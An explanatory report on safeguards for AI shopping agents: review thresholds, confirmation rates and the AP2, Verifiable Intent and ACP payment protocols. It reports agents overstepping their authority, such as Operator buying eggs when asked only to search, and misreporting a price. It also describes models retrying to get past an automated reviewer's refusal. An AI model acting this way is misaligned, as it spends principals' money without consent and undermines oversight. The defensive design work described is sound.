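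The software should compare the full address instead of the name of a saved entry, because otherwise someone who changes the street address saved under "Office" can redirect every later order. The agent also should not be able to edit the address book or message the shop or delivery firm without a check, because many shops and delivery firms let a customer redirect a parcel after payment. Gift cards often arrive as a code by email, so a rule that only rejects unfamiliar street addresses would let them through. The software should therefore refuse any order that has no physical delivery.

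Quantity limits catch mistakes that a budget cap allows, such as repeated orders for the same box of paper. A limit of one box per month stops the second order. The software should count an order as soon as the agent places it, because the agent could order again during the several days before delivery.

The limit also needs a unit that doesn't depend on package size. A quantity of "1" could mean a ream of 500 sheets, a box of 5,000 or a pallet. WIC gives each food category a common unit, so that different package sizes draw on the same balance. The office could count paper in sheets and allow 5,000 a month. Its software would then need the size of each pack, which it can't get from the price and shop name.

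### Age, licences and dangerous goods

Sellers may also refuse an order because the law prohibits the sale to a minor or requires a licence, or because delivery firms restrict flammable or corrosive goods. Many of these checks rely on a person placing the order, so some work badly when the buyer is software.

| Seller's check | What happens when an agent orders |
|---|---|
| A box to tick that says "I am over 18" | The agent can tick it, so the check proves nothing |
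| A name and date of birth matched with official records | It can confirm the principal's age, but not who asked the agent to order |
| Proof of age at the door | It still works, because a person has to accept the parcel |
| A licence on file with a business account | It confirms that the business has a licence, but anyone who can instruct the agent may benefit from it |
| A maximum quantity per customer | It works within one account, but less well if the agent can open others |
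| Packing and shipping rules for hazardous goods | They still work, because they depend on the product and the route |

When an agent places the order, the most reliable checks are those on the product or on the person who accepts the delivery. Checks on the account help only if the office controls who can instruct the agent. For example, a laboratory licensed to buy a regulated chemical should not let its general office agent use the licensed account.

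The seller's checks also do more to enforce the law than to meet the office's needs. An adult can legally buy many strong solvents, so a seller may correctly approve the $14 bottle even though nobody at the office wants it near the printer. The office still needs its own item list to block it.

### Where the product data comes from

An item list works only if the shop describes its goods accurately. In a physical shop, the cashier scans the barcode on the product, but an online buyer depends on data the seller entered. A dishonest seller could list a gift card as stationery. A signed AP2 mandate can name the permitted items, but its item check depends on the same data.

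Honest sellers make mistakes too. *Why Authorized Product List (APL) Is Important to Your EBT Implementation*, by Normandeau and Chilcoat, explains that some tills store the whole product code while others drop the final check digit. One system may record a product as 40112 and another as 4011. Software that compares the two codes without allowing for this will refuse an approved product.

On a marketplace, the quality of product data depends on many sellers. Amazon accepts health cards for eligible products, and tells sellers who want a product added to confirm that it meets the criteria and that its data and product code are correct. The outside standard for eligibility helps because sellers don't decide alone what counts as medical. Ordinary office purchases usually have no such standard.

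Checking receipts afterwards is not an easy substitute, because a receipt may not identify the exact item. In the data that Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas used, 23% of 7.5 million soda items had no product code, partly because shops abbreviate the descriptions on receipts. The researchers assumed these items were each 12 ounces, the most common size. That is reasonable for estimating average purchases, but an office needs to know the actual size of a particular bottle to approve it.

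The USDA can make undercover purchases and exclude a shop that breaks its rules. An office has less power over sellers, but it can drop a shop from its allowed list and check what arrives. If someone scans each product's barcode when opening the parcel, the office's software can compare the barcode with the approved order. This catches a substituted product only after payment, so the office should scan deliveries before the return period ends.

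## When should a person approve a purchase?

An item list can block the solvent, but it won't stop the agent from ordering more paper when the cupboard already holds six boxes, or from buying the $45 headphones that the colleague who asked for them will take home. A person who looks at the order before payment might notice either problem. Reviews take time, though, and most orders will be fine, so the office needs a way to decide which orders a person should see.

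### The price at which a review pays

Suppose the agent proposes an order with price P. Let p be the chance that the order is wrong, s the share of the price the office loses on a wrong order after returning what it can, r the chance that the reviewer notices the mistake, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the office can expect to lose p × s × P on the order. A review prevents a fraction r of that loss, so it pays for itself when

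r × p × s × P > c.

The approval threshold is the price at which the two sides are equal, which is c ÷ (r × p × s).

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of orders are wrong, a wrong order costs the office 60% of its price in postage, fees and staff time, and the reviewer notices 70% of mistakes. If the reviewer's time costs $30 per hour, a three-minute review costs $1.50. Review then saves more than it costs, on average, for orders above $1.50 ÷ (0.7 × 0.02 × 0.6), or about $179.

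With these values, the office should not review its ordinary orders. Reviewing a $46 box of paper would save 39 cents on average and cost $1.50. Reviewing a purchase of data that costs a fraction of a cent would cost far more than the data.

The threshold depends heavily on p, which the office will know only roughly. An office that places eight orders per month and finds no mistakes in a year could still have an error rate of 3%, which would put the threshold at about $119. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the threshold rises to $714. An office that changes models should reconsider its threshold.

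The formula also assumes that the reviewer never refuses a good order. If the manager refuses 3% of good orders, and each refusal costs $10 in delay and extra work, the threshold rises to about $214.

For some goods, the price is a poor guide to the possible loss. If the wrong $14 bottle of solvent could cause $500 of damage, the office should use $500 in place of s × P. A review then saves $7 on average, so it is worth doing whatever the bottle's price.

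### Triggers other than price

Some features of an order make a mistake more likely or harder to undo. The table changes only p and s and keeps the same reviewer and $1.50 cost. The values are again invented.

| Feature of the order | Chance it is wrong (p) | Share of price lost (s) | Review above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 2% | 60% | $179 |
| No right of return | 2% | 100% | $107 |
| New seller | 10% | 60% | $36 |
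| Unusual quantity | 15% | 60% | $24 |
| New seller and no right of return | 10% | 100% | $21 |
| New delivery address | 30% | 100% | $7 |

Orders to a new address have the lowest approval threshold because the office probably can't recover goods that went to a stranger. If the office already blocks every address but its own, it can instead send orders for other addresses to a person for approval.

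The office's software can detect all of these from the checkout and past orders without using the model. It should also add up recent orders for the same item. Otherwise the agent could buy $200 of paper as two $100 orders and avoid the $179 threshold.

None of these price thresholds would reliably have stopped Operator's $31.43 egg purchase. Fowler had used Instacart before, or at least had a card saved there, and a dozen eggs is not an unusual quantity. The purchase was wrong because he had asked only for a search. A shopping agent therefore also needs approval, at any price, when the request did not clearly ask for a purchase.

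### How often agents ask

When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it promised a confirmation step. This step came partly from training and partly from the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes a copy of the prompt that Johann Rehberger obtained. The prompt required confirmation before the final step of a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart.

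In the egg case, the model failed to keep those two steps separate. According to The Washington Post, Fowler had told Operator that it could add more eggs to an order at the first shop to check the final price. Operator had permission to fill a cart, but it made a purchase at another shop. OpenAI said it was examining why Operator "occasionally" failed to ask, and that it had started working on stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations.

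OpenAI measures how often its agents ask for approval when they should, and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The figures below come from OpenAI (2025) for Operator, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Agent or model | Asked before financial transactions | General confirmation rate |
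|---|---|---|
| Operator, original version | Not given | 92% |
| Operator, May 2025 version | 100% | 94% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, July 2026 | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | 100% | 93% |

Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI considers the 91% for ChatGPT agent an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. The same system card puts the two versions of Operator at 90.8% and 92.1%, slightly below the earlier figures. OpenAI introduced a new version of the test with GPT-5.4, so the 2025 and 2026 rows are not directly comparable.

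Asking before 98% of purchases is a good result, but it still means buying without asking one time in 50. If that rate held, an office agent that placed eight orders a month would do so about twice a year.

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI also changed how its models learn when to ask for confirmation. Earlier models learned a single confirmation policy in training. According to OpenAI, the newer ones learn to follow a written policy, part of which OpenAI sets for high-risk actions and part of which a developer can change. OpenAI can therefore correct a bad rule quickly, and the developer of a shopping agent can set a rule that suits it. As a result, two shopping agents that use the same model may ask for approval at quite different times.

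thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, worries that high confirmation rates may not carry over to situations nobody thought to test. Harder tests give some support for this. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, OpenAI placed models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish.

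| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the written policy | With the written policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so ordinary shopping should produce far fewer. The results still show how much the older models relied on the written policy. With the policy, Sol's rate fell by about four-fifths, while Astra's fell by about a third from a much lower starting rate. A developer who builds a shopping agent on an older model without the policy takes a large and avoidable risk.

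Even Astra with its policy made some unauthorised transactions, so the office shouldn't rely on the model to ask for approval. The office's payment software can withhold the money until a person approves, as Link does by issuing a card only after approval. The order then fails if the model doesn't ask for approval, a safeguard that Operator lacked.

### Too many requests

An agent can reach a high confirmation rate by asking about every purchase, but a manager who has approved forty good orders in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. If tired reviewers notice only 20% of mistakes, the threshold in the first example rises from $179 to $625.

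That figure is based on a tired reviewer still spending three minutes on each order. If the reviewer taps "approve" after ten seconds, the review costs the office about 8 cents and is worth its cost for any order above about $35. But a reviewer that quick misses four mistakes in five, so the office shouldn't rely on quick approvals for an expensive order.

An agent may do better to ask for approval less often. Suppose a larger company's agent places 200 orders per month. Of these, 180 are routine $40 orders, each with a 1% chance of a mistake, and 20 are unusual $200 orders, each with a 10% chance. As before, a wrong order costs 60% of its price.

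| Review policy | Mistakes noticed | Loss prevented | Cost of reviews | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes on every order | 20% | $57 | $300 | −$243 |
| Ten seconds on every order | 20% | $57 | $17 | +$40 |
| Three minutes on the unusual orders only | 70% | $168 | $30 | +$138 |

Reviewing a tenth of the orders prevents about three times as much loss, provided the shorter queue keeps the reviewer alert. The company could test this by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong order to the queue and recording whether the reviewer refuses it. The payment software would have to block that order even if the reviewer approved it.

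OpenAI has also tried to make users watch the agent as it works. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT agent worked on a sensitive site, such as the user's email or bank account, a "Watch Mode" paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This is reasonable for a bank account but expensive for shopping. Watching a ten-minute session would cost $5 at the manager's rate, which would be worthwhile only for orders above about $595.

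The content of the approval request also affects r. Fowler also asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one at $13 per month, but the provider's page showed a plan that cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying. If an approval request repeats the agent's summary, even a careful reviewer may approve a mistake that the summary hides. The software should take the items, quantities, delivered total, seller and address from the checkout and show them beside the user's original request and any recent orders for the same thing.

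The approver should also be someone other than the person who made the request. A colleague who wants the headphones would approve them, so r would be zero for that kind of misuse.

### Approving carts, conditions or past orders

The office can have a person approve each cart, approve conditions in advance, or check orders afterwards while it can still cancel them. It can use different methods for different purchases.

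Approving each cart gives the manager the most information. The manager sees the actual product, the delivered price and the address before any money is spent, and can consider things nobody has written down, such as an office move next month that makes it unwise to stock up. This makes it the best method for a first order from a new seller, or for anything expensive that the office can't return.

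Requiring a person's approval works poorly for routine supplies. The agent has to wait for an answer, and the price or stock may change in the meantime. When Operator appeared, Futurism objected that having to confirm important steps undercuts the idea of an agent that acts for its user. The objection is weaker when the agent has spent an hour comparing printers and the manager needs three minutes to approve one, but approving a monthly box of paper could take longer than ordering it by hand.

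For the paper, the manager could instead approve conditions once: one box of 5,000 sheets per month, from any of three shops, for up to $55 delivered to the office. If the rule takes ten minutes to write, it costs $5 and saves time from the fourth order onwards. Ordinary code can enforce every part of it. The manager also makes the decision when there is time to think, instead of in response to an alert.

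OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own and can add Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before the dot acts.

Conditions work badly when circumstances change and nobody updates them. OpenAI tested whether dots could keep track of what they were allowed to do over a series of tasks, when the limits often changed without the user saying so. Moderate breaches of the limits occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the breaches was severe. Typical examples were carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, so the percentages don't measure how often an agent makes a bad purchase. But an agent that does the office's shopping for months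 will complete many more than ten tasks.

The dots did much better when the change was explicit. In another test, OpenAI changed the situation partway through a task, and the dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission itself explicitly changed. An office should therefore withdraw permissions explicitly and give each one an end date. If it stops using a supplier, it should remove that supplier from the rule rather than expect the agent to infer this from an email.

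A second model can do some of the work of checking individual orders against the standing conditions. OpenAI uses one, called Auto-review, to block certain risky actions by its agents. To test it for dots, the company altered records of real work by its employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories, including spending money without enough approval. The reviewer performed well overall, but slightly less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. The office should send those unclear cases to a person.

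A refusal only works if the agent stops trying to make the purchase. In a test involving office work, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Auto-review's refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same action, while GPT-6 Astra never did. After the manager refuses a $58 box of paper, the office's software should temporarily block similar orders so that the agent can't keep asking until someone approves one by mistake.

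Checking orders after purchase avoids the wait for approval and lets the manager review many orders together. Three separate orders for a $46 box of paper look harmless one at a time, but the duplication is obvious in a list. If a list of ten orders takes five minutes to read, the check costs 25 cents per order. If the manager still notices 70% of mistakes and can cancel every wrong order in time, the check saves more than it costs for orders above about $30. If it is already too late to cancel half the orders, that threshold rises to about $60. Both figures are well below the $179 threshold for individual approval.

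The savings depend on when the manager checks the orders. Cancelling a wrong $46 order before it ships may cost nothing. Returning it after delivery would cost about $28 at the 60% loss assumed earlier, and if the manager notices the mistake only after the return period ends, the office would lose the full $46. A weekly check is therefore too slow for a shop that ships the same day, unless the shop agrees to hold the office's orders.

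Groceries leave even less time. Fowler learned of his purchase within minutes, and the eggs still arrived at his door.

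## What does a signed mandate prove?

A standing approval, such as one box of paper a month for up to $55, normally stays in the office's own software. The shop and the card issuer never see it, so they can't tell whether an order fits it. A mandate is a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. The agent presents it with the order, so the shop and the card issuer can each check the order against it before payment.

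Mandates rely on two tools from cryptography, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a different one, so two firms can compare codes to confirm that they hold the same order. A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret and signs with, and a matching public key, which anyone who has it can use to check the signature. If someone changes a signed limit from $50 to $500, the check fails. A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key on exactly this text, but not that they read it carefully.

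### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. The first version had three mandates, as Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta explain in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026). An Intent Mandate recorded what the user wanted, a Cart Mandate recorded the finished order, and a Payment Mandate authorised the payment. That version mainly covered purchases that the user approved on the spot. In April 2026, version 0.2 added purchases that an agent completes while the user is away, according to Aviv, Gandh and colleagues in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026).

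Version 0.2 has only two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each has an open form, which sets conditions, and a closed form, which specifies one finished order. The open Checkout Mandate roughly replaces the old Intent Mandate, and the closed one replaces the Cart Mandate. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, whose working groups on payments and agent authentication are continuing work on the standard.

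AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles.

| Role | Job | Who might do it for the office |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, fills the cart and presents the mandates | The office's agent |
| Trusted surface | Shows a person the mandate and obtains consent | A screen in a wallet app |
| Credential provider | Checks the Payment Mandate and releases a means of payment | The wallet that holds the office's card |
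| Merchant | Signs the final order and checks the Checkout Mandate | The paper shop |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the payment belongs to this order, then processes it | The shop's payment firm |

One company can take several roles. The firm that runs the agent might also supply the approval screen and the wallet, and would have the duties of all three. The approval screen must not use a language model. The shop, the wallet and the processor may use one to communicate, but ordinary code must carry out every check. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker.

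### Buying with the user present

If the office manager is at the screen, a purchase works as follows.

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the final order.
2. The agent prepares a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed order.
3. The approval screen shows the manager both mandates. The manager confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen signs them.
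4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with its current cart.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to that order and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

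If someone swaps in a more expensive box of paper after step 3, the hash of the order changes and the shop's check fails. An ordinary checkout page gives much of the same protection when a person is looking at it, and according to AP2, such a page can often replace these steps. Mandates add more protection when no person reviews the order.

### Buying with the user absent

In this case the manager signs open mandates in advance and leaves. The mandates contain the conditions, an expiry time and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it writes the closed mandates and signs them with its private key. It presents the open and closed mandates together so each firm can compare the order with the manager's conditions. Someone who copied the open mandates could not use them without the agent's private key.

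The agent may not try a second order under the same mandate until it has a signed receipt rejecting the first. This would prevent the earlier accident, in which a confirmation page failed to load and the agent bought three boxes of paper at $46 each. A page that fails to load is not a rejection, so the agent has to wait. However, if the first order fails without producing a receipt, the office gets no paper until someone resolves the problem.

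The shop can still send the order back to the manager for confirmation, or it may not support mandates. UCP (2026), the shopping protocol that AP2 works with most closely, treats mandates as an extension, and each platform declares whether it supports them. Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. An office that plans to rely on mandates should first ask its usual shops whether they check them.

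### A $199 shoe and a $200 limit

The documentation describes one purchase made while the user is absent. The user wants a gold trainer, the SuperShoe Limited Edition, in women's size 9. The conditions below come from AP2's *Payment Mandate* and *Checkout Mandate*.

| Condition in the open mandates | The agent's order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20000 cents | 19900 cents | Pass, with $1 to spare |
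| Pay only the shop called Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant | Pass |
| One pair with this product identifier | One pair, same identifier | Pass |
| Use within one hour | The agent signed the payment 13 seconds later | Pass |
| Use this payment only with this Checkout Mandate | The hashes match | Pass |

In the example, the total is only slightly below the limit. It equals the price of the shoes, with nothing added for standard shipping. If the shop charged $8 for delivery, the total would be 20700 cents and the payment would fail, so a user who wants the shoes should set a limit that allows for delivery.

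The final card charge could still be higher than the mandate allows, because AP2 doesn't change how networks and issuers process a charge. If Visa's 15% tolerance applied to this order, the shop could presumably authorise $199 and then collect up to $228.85.

A mandate's value as proof also depends on who signed it. AP2 allows either the user or the company that runs the agent to sign. If the user signs, a bank or other issuer gives them a digital credential, and they sign with their own key. If the company signs, it first shows the user the conditions and then uses the company's key. The shoe example uses a company key, so the signature proves only that the company vouches for the user's consent, and a shop has to decide whether it trusts that company. The company must keep its key where the agent can't reach it, or the agent could approve its own purchases.

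### A $1,000 budget

A separate rule caps the total of several purchases. It uses the same test as a card's monthly limit, adding each new payment to the running total and comparing the result with the cap. The orders below show how this works with a $1,000 budget.

| Order | Total before | Total if approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $0 | $400 | Pass |
| $350 | $400 | $750 | Pass |
| $300 | $750 | $1,050 | Fail |
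| $250 instead | $750 | $1,000 | Pass |

The failed order adds nothing to the total, so the agent can still spend the remaining $250.

The budget covers everything the agent buys under that mandate and, unlike a card's monthly limit, never resets. AP2's setting for monthly payments controls how often the agent may pay, so a $400 budget with that setting would allow one order a month until the $400 ran out. To give the agent $400 per month, the manager could sign a new mandate each month with a $400 budget, a $50 maximum per purchase and payments on demand.

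The budget rule adds up approved payments and doesn't mention refunds. If the office returns $9 of pens, the agent's remaining budget probably doesn't go back up by $9. This is the safer reading, for the same reasons as with card limits, but the documentation doesn't specify it, so the wallet's developer has to decide.

The limit on the number of payments is also slightly unclear. If a mandate allows at most 12 payments, the test passes when 12 is greater than or equal to "the current occurrences". The agent can make 12 payments if that count includes the payment under review, but 13 if it includes only earlier ones. The difference is trivial for a monthly $46 box of paper, but a developer should settle which count applies before relying on the limit for expensive purchases.

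### How the item rule works

The item rule has to match the cart's contents to the user's request. In the documentation's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with a red pair of shoes and a blue pair has the right number of items, and both are permitted, but the order is wrong because it has no socks.

AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard problem in computer science about how much can pass through a network of pipes. Each requirement (shoes, socks) gets a pipe from the source, as wide as the quantity the user wants. Each product in the cart gets a pipe to the drain, as wide as the quantity in the cart. An unlimited pipe joins a requirement to every product that satisfies it. If F is the largest possible flow, the cart passes only when

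F = total quantity required = total quantity in the cart.

In the wrong cart, one unit can flow from the shoe requirement to either the red or the blue pair. None can flow from the sock requirement, because no product in the cart matches it. The largest flow is therefore 1, but the user required 2.

| Cart | Largest flow | Required | In the cart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoes and socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
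| Red shoes and blue shoes | 1 | 2 | 2 | Fail |
| Red shoes only | 1 | 2 | 1 | Fail |
| Red shoes, blue shoes and socks | 2 | 2 | 3 | Fail |

A simpler method would handle these carts, but it could fail when two requirements overlap. Suppose the office wants one pack of pens in blue or black, and a second pack that must be black. The cart has one blue pack and one black. A program that assigns the black pack to the first requirement has only the blue pack left for the second, so it rejects a valid order. The flow method assigns the blue pack to the first requirement and the black pack to the second.

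The rule is strict about quantities, which suits an office that worries about unwanted goods. If the shop added a free sample to the cart as a separate item, the order would fail. It would also fail if the socks were missing, because the agent can't buy the shoes now and the socks later under the same Checkout Mandate. AP2's designers left out split orders because they had not settled how to prevent duplicates.

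### Who checks each rule

| Rule | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Permitted shops and items | The shop |
| Maximum per purchase, permitted payees and cards, payment dates | The credential provider, and the card network if it takes part |
| Total budget and number of payments | The same firms, using a record of earlier payments |
| Payment belongs to this order | The payment processor |
| No second order while the first is unresolved | Ordinary code in the shopping agent, though the payment firms may also refuse |

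The shop checks the items in its own sale, which is a weakness if it is careless or dishonest. Other firms check the amount, so the shop can't raise the price above the user's maximum without help. The office should still compare the delivered goods with the order.

The budget works only if someone keeps a running total, which the documentation requires but doesn't assign to a particular firm. The credential provider is the obvious choice, since it has to check the budget before it releases each token, and a shop sees only its own sales. If a mandate allows two cards from different providers, each provider might count only the payments it handled. The agent could then spend $600 through each, or $1,200 in total, under a $1,000 budget. The manager can avoid this by allowing only one card.

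The card industry has noticed the same problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 per month on groceries. A fourth purchase could exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, the standards body jointly owned by the major card networks, has proposed a shared service where payment firms could register and look up shoppers' instructions to their agents.

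Splitting the checks also protects the user's privacy. The shop receives the Checkout Mandate, while the price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment firms. Hiding the limit helps the agent bargain, because a seller who knows that the agent can pay $55 has less reason to offer $46. This protection is weaker when a shop processes its own payments, since it may see the limit. If the manager allows three paper shops, the agent can also show each shop only its own entry on the list.

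### Conditions that the standard rules cannot express

The standard item rule compares product identifiers, which are often the shop's own stock numbers, so it cannot express "any suitable chair". A manager who wants a chair for less than $200 has to approve a list of particular chairs, and the rule will reject a new model even if it would suit the office. Even the monthly box of paper may need three identifiers if the agent can buy it from three shops.

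The manager could leave out the item rule and keep only the price and shop limits. The mandate would then allow anything the shop sells within the price limit, including the solvent. AP2's own example of a hard request is two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The rules can enforce the price and the number of tickets, but no one can check "close to the main stage" until it is turned into a list of acceptable tickets.

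Developers can add new rules if they define the format and the test. A firm that doesn't recognise a rule must treat it as failed. This is the right default, because ignoring an unknown rule could allow a purchase the user wanted to prevent. But if a shop hasn't installed a new rule about chairs, the manager will have to approve those orders in person.

The ten standard rules have two more gaps for physical goods. None covers the delivery address, and none lets the user require a right of return, although the shop's order in the shoe example mentions 30-day returns. The office's own software should check the address and the return terms before the agent signs.

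The documentation is also inconsistent about cents and dollars. The rule for a single purchase specifies whole cents, and the shoe example's limit of 20000 follows it. But the short example next to the rule has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which look like dollars. The budget example is 1000.00, and the shoe's price in the cart is 199.0.

Confusing dollars with cents could defeat the limit. Software that read 20000 as dollars would allow a $20,000 purchase, while software that read 1000.00 as cents would stop the agent after $10. Developers should check the current documentation, then test their software with an order one cent above the limit.

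### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

On 5 March 2026, Mastercard introduced a related system, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and published for anyone to use. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, said the company would build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, in the following months.

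The record has up to three layers, according to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification.

| Layer | Who signs it | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity, card details and device key | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | A final order, or conditions and the agent's key | About 15 minutes for a final order, 24 hours to 30 days for conditions |
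| 3 | The agent | The final payment for the card network and the final order for the shop | About five minutes |

Each layer contains the public key used to check the next, so a firm can trace an agent's payment back to the user and the card. If the user approves the final order in person, the third layer is unnecessary. Because conditions can last at most 30 days, the manager would have to renew the order for paper every month. This is a small nuisance, but also a useful reminder to check whether the office still needs it.

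In one of Mastercard's examples, a user asks for a racket and some balls for less than $300 from Tennis Warehouse. Software can enforce the amount and the shop, but product names, brands, colours and sizes are only informational. A user who needs a size 9 shoe therefore can't rely on a "9" in the description. The product identifier has to distinguish the sizes, as it does in AP2's shoe example.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap a great deal. Both have rules for shops, items, payees and amounts, and both link the payment to the order with a hash. AP2 also sets out the roles in a purchase, the order of the steps and the receipts. Verifiable Intent focuses on the signed record and can work with AP2 or other payment protocols. It is stricter about who signs, because its second layer always needs a key on the user's device. The FIDO Alliance adds that the user must complete a biometric step,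 such as a fingerprint scan, before the agent can buy.

Both systems' standard rules describe the purchase itself. Borthwick, who has drafted a way to add rules about outside conditions, notes that Verifiable Intent's rules cover what the agent may purchase and how it may settle payment. A rule such as "Buy paper only if fewer than two boxes remain" depends on something outside the purchase. The shop cannot check the office's cupboard, so the office would have to.

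### What a valid mandate leaves open

If every signature and check is sound, the office can show that a particular key approved certain conditions, that a particular agent placed the order, and that the order met the conditions. This is much better evidence than the agent's own account. Operator misreported the cost of the eggs, but a closed mandate would have contained the amount Operator asked to pay.

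The conditions may still not match what the person wanted. In the egg case, Fowler asked Operator for a search. If the shop had required a mandate and Fowler had never signed one, the order would have failed. But suppose Operator had turned the request into a mandate for a dozen eggs at up to $35, and Fowler had tapped "approve" without reading it closely. The $31.43 purchase would have passed, and the mandate would have been good evidence that he had agreed to it, even though he didn't want it.

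The agent may also make a bad purchase even when the mandate's conditions are sensible. Like a budget cap, a mandate for paper at up to $55 allows a $54 box when another shop charges $46, or a box that nobody needs. If the colleague who wants the headphones also signs the mandate, it makes that purchase look more legitimate than it was.

For physical goods, the record also ends before delivery. The Checkout Receipt shows that the shop accepted the order, and the Payment Receipt shows what happened to the payment. Neither shows whether the parcel arrived or contained the right goods.

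### What the security reviews require

Debi and colleagues tested a shopping agent built on AP2's first version and found that signatures protect an approved purchase from later changes, but not the reasoning that led to it. Aviv and colleagues reviewed version 0.2 and concluded that valid signatures alone do not ensure a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information behind it.

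The most useful protections therefore apply before anyone signs. The approval screen should show the exact maximum, such as "up to $50.00", instead of a vague description of the price. It should also state clearly when the mandate doesn't restrict who receives the money, because people easily overlook a missing rule. If the user asked for a $50 limit and the mandate allows more, the software should refuse to sign it. It should sign only the text it displayed. Aviv and colleagues recommend all of these checks, which take little work compared with the cryptography that follows.

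A fixed policy outside the model should also decide when to involve a person. A shop can report that delivery costs $6, and the agent can pass this on, but the shop's statement should never raise the limit without the manager's approval. Debi and colleagues similarly want software outside the model to check each request for sensitive data, such as stored payment details.

After signing, each firm should make its own checks instead of relying on another firm's assurance. A closed mandate should work only once, and an open one should work again only if the user allowed repeat payments and the running total is still within the budget. These requirements limit the damage a deceived agent can do, but they don't ensure that it chooses the better product.

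The office should also keep its own records. In a dispute, the agent or the shop may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate and its receipt, and the agent or the payment firms may have the Payment Mandate. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them, provide an automatic way to retrieve the Checkout Mandate, or settle how much weight a bank or court should give them. Neither mandate has a standard field for the user's original request, so the office should save the colleague's message with the mandates so that someone can later compare what the colleague asked for with what the manager signed.

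## What do the other agent payment protocols control?

A signed mandate records what the office manager agreed to, but the agent still has to place the order, convince the shop that it isn't a malicious bot, and pay. Other protocols (sets of rules for the messages between companies' software) cover these steps. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) connect agents to shops' checkouts. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop recognise an agent on its ordinary website, and Visa and Mastercard both issue payment tokens for agents. Most of these control less than an AP2 mandate does.

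### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in 2025, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* names Meta as a co-developer. ACP's *Architecture* divides a purchase among four parties. The buyer reviews the order and authorises payment inside the agent's interface. The agent sends the order to the shop. The shop calculates the price, takes the payment and ships the goods. A payment provider, such as Stripe, issues a payment token and enforces the token's limits.

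These limits form the token's "allowance". The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* requires an allowance to specify a shop, a checkout session (one particular order in progress), a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The only allowance type is "one_time", so each order needs a new token.

### A $45 order for pens

Suppose the office's agent orders three packs of pens at $12 each. The sequence below follows the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers*, but the prices are invented.

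1. The agent sends the shop the pens' product identifier, the quantity and the office's address.
2. The shop replies with the price, $36, and its delivery options. It marks the order as not ready for payment, because nobody has chosen a delivery method.
3. The agent chooses standard delivery for $6. The shop adds $3 in tax, returns a total of $45 and marks the order as ready.
4. The agent's interface shows the order to the manager, who authorises payment.
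5. The company that runs the agent sends the card details to the payment provider. The allowance is 4500 cents, for this shop and this checkout session, and expires in 15 minutes.
6. The provider stores the card details and returns a token.
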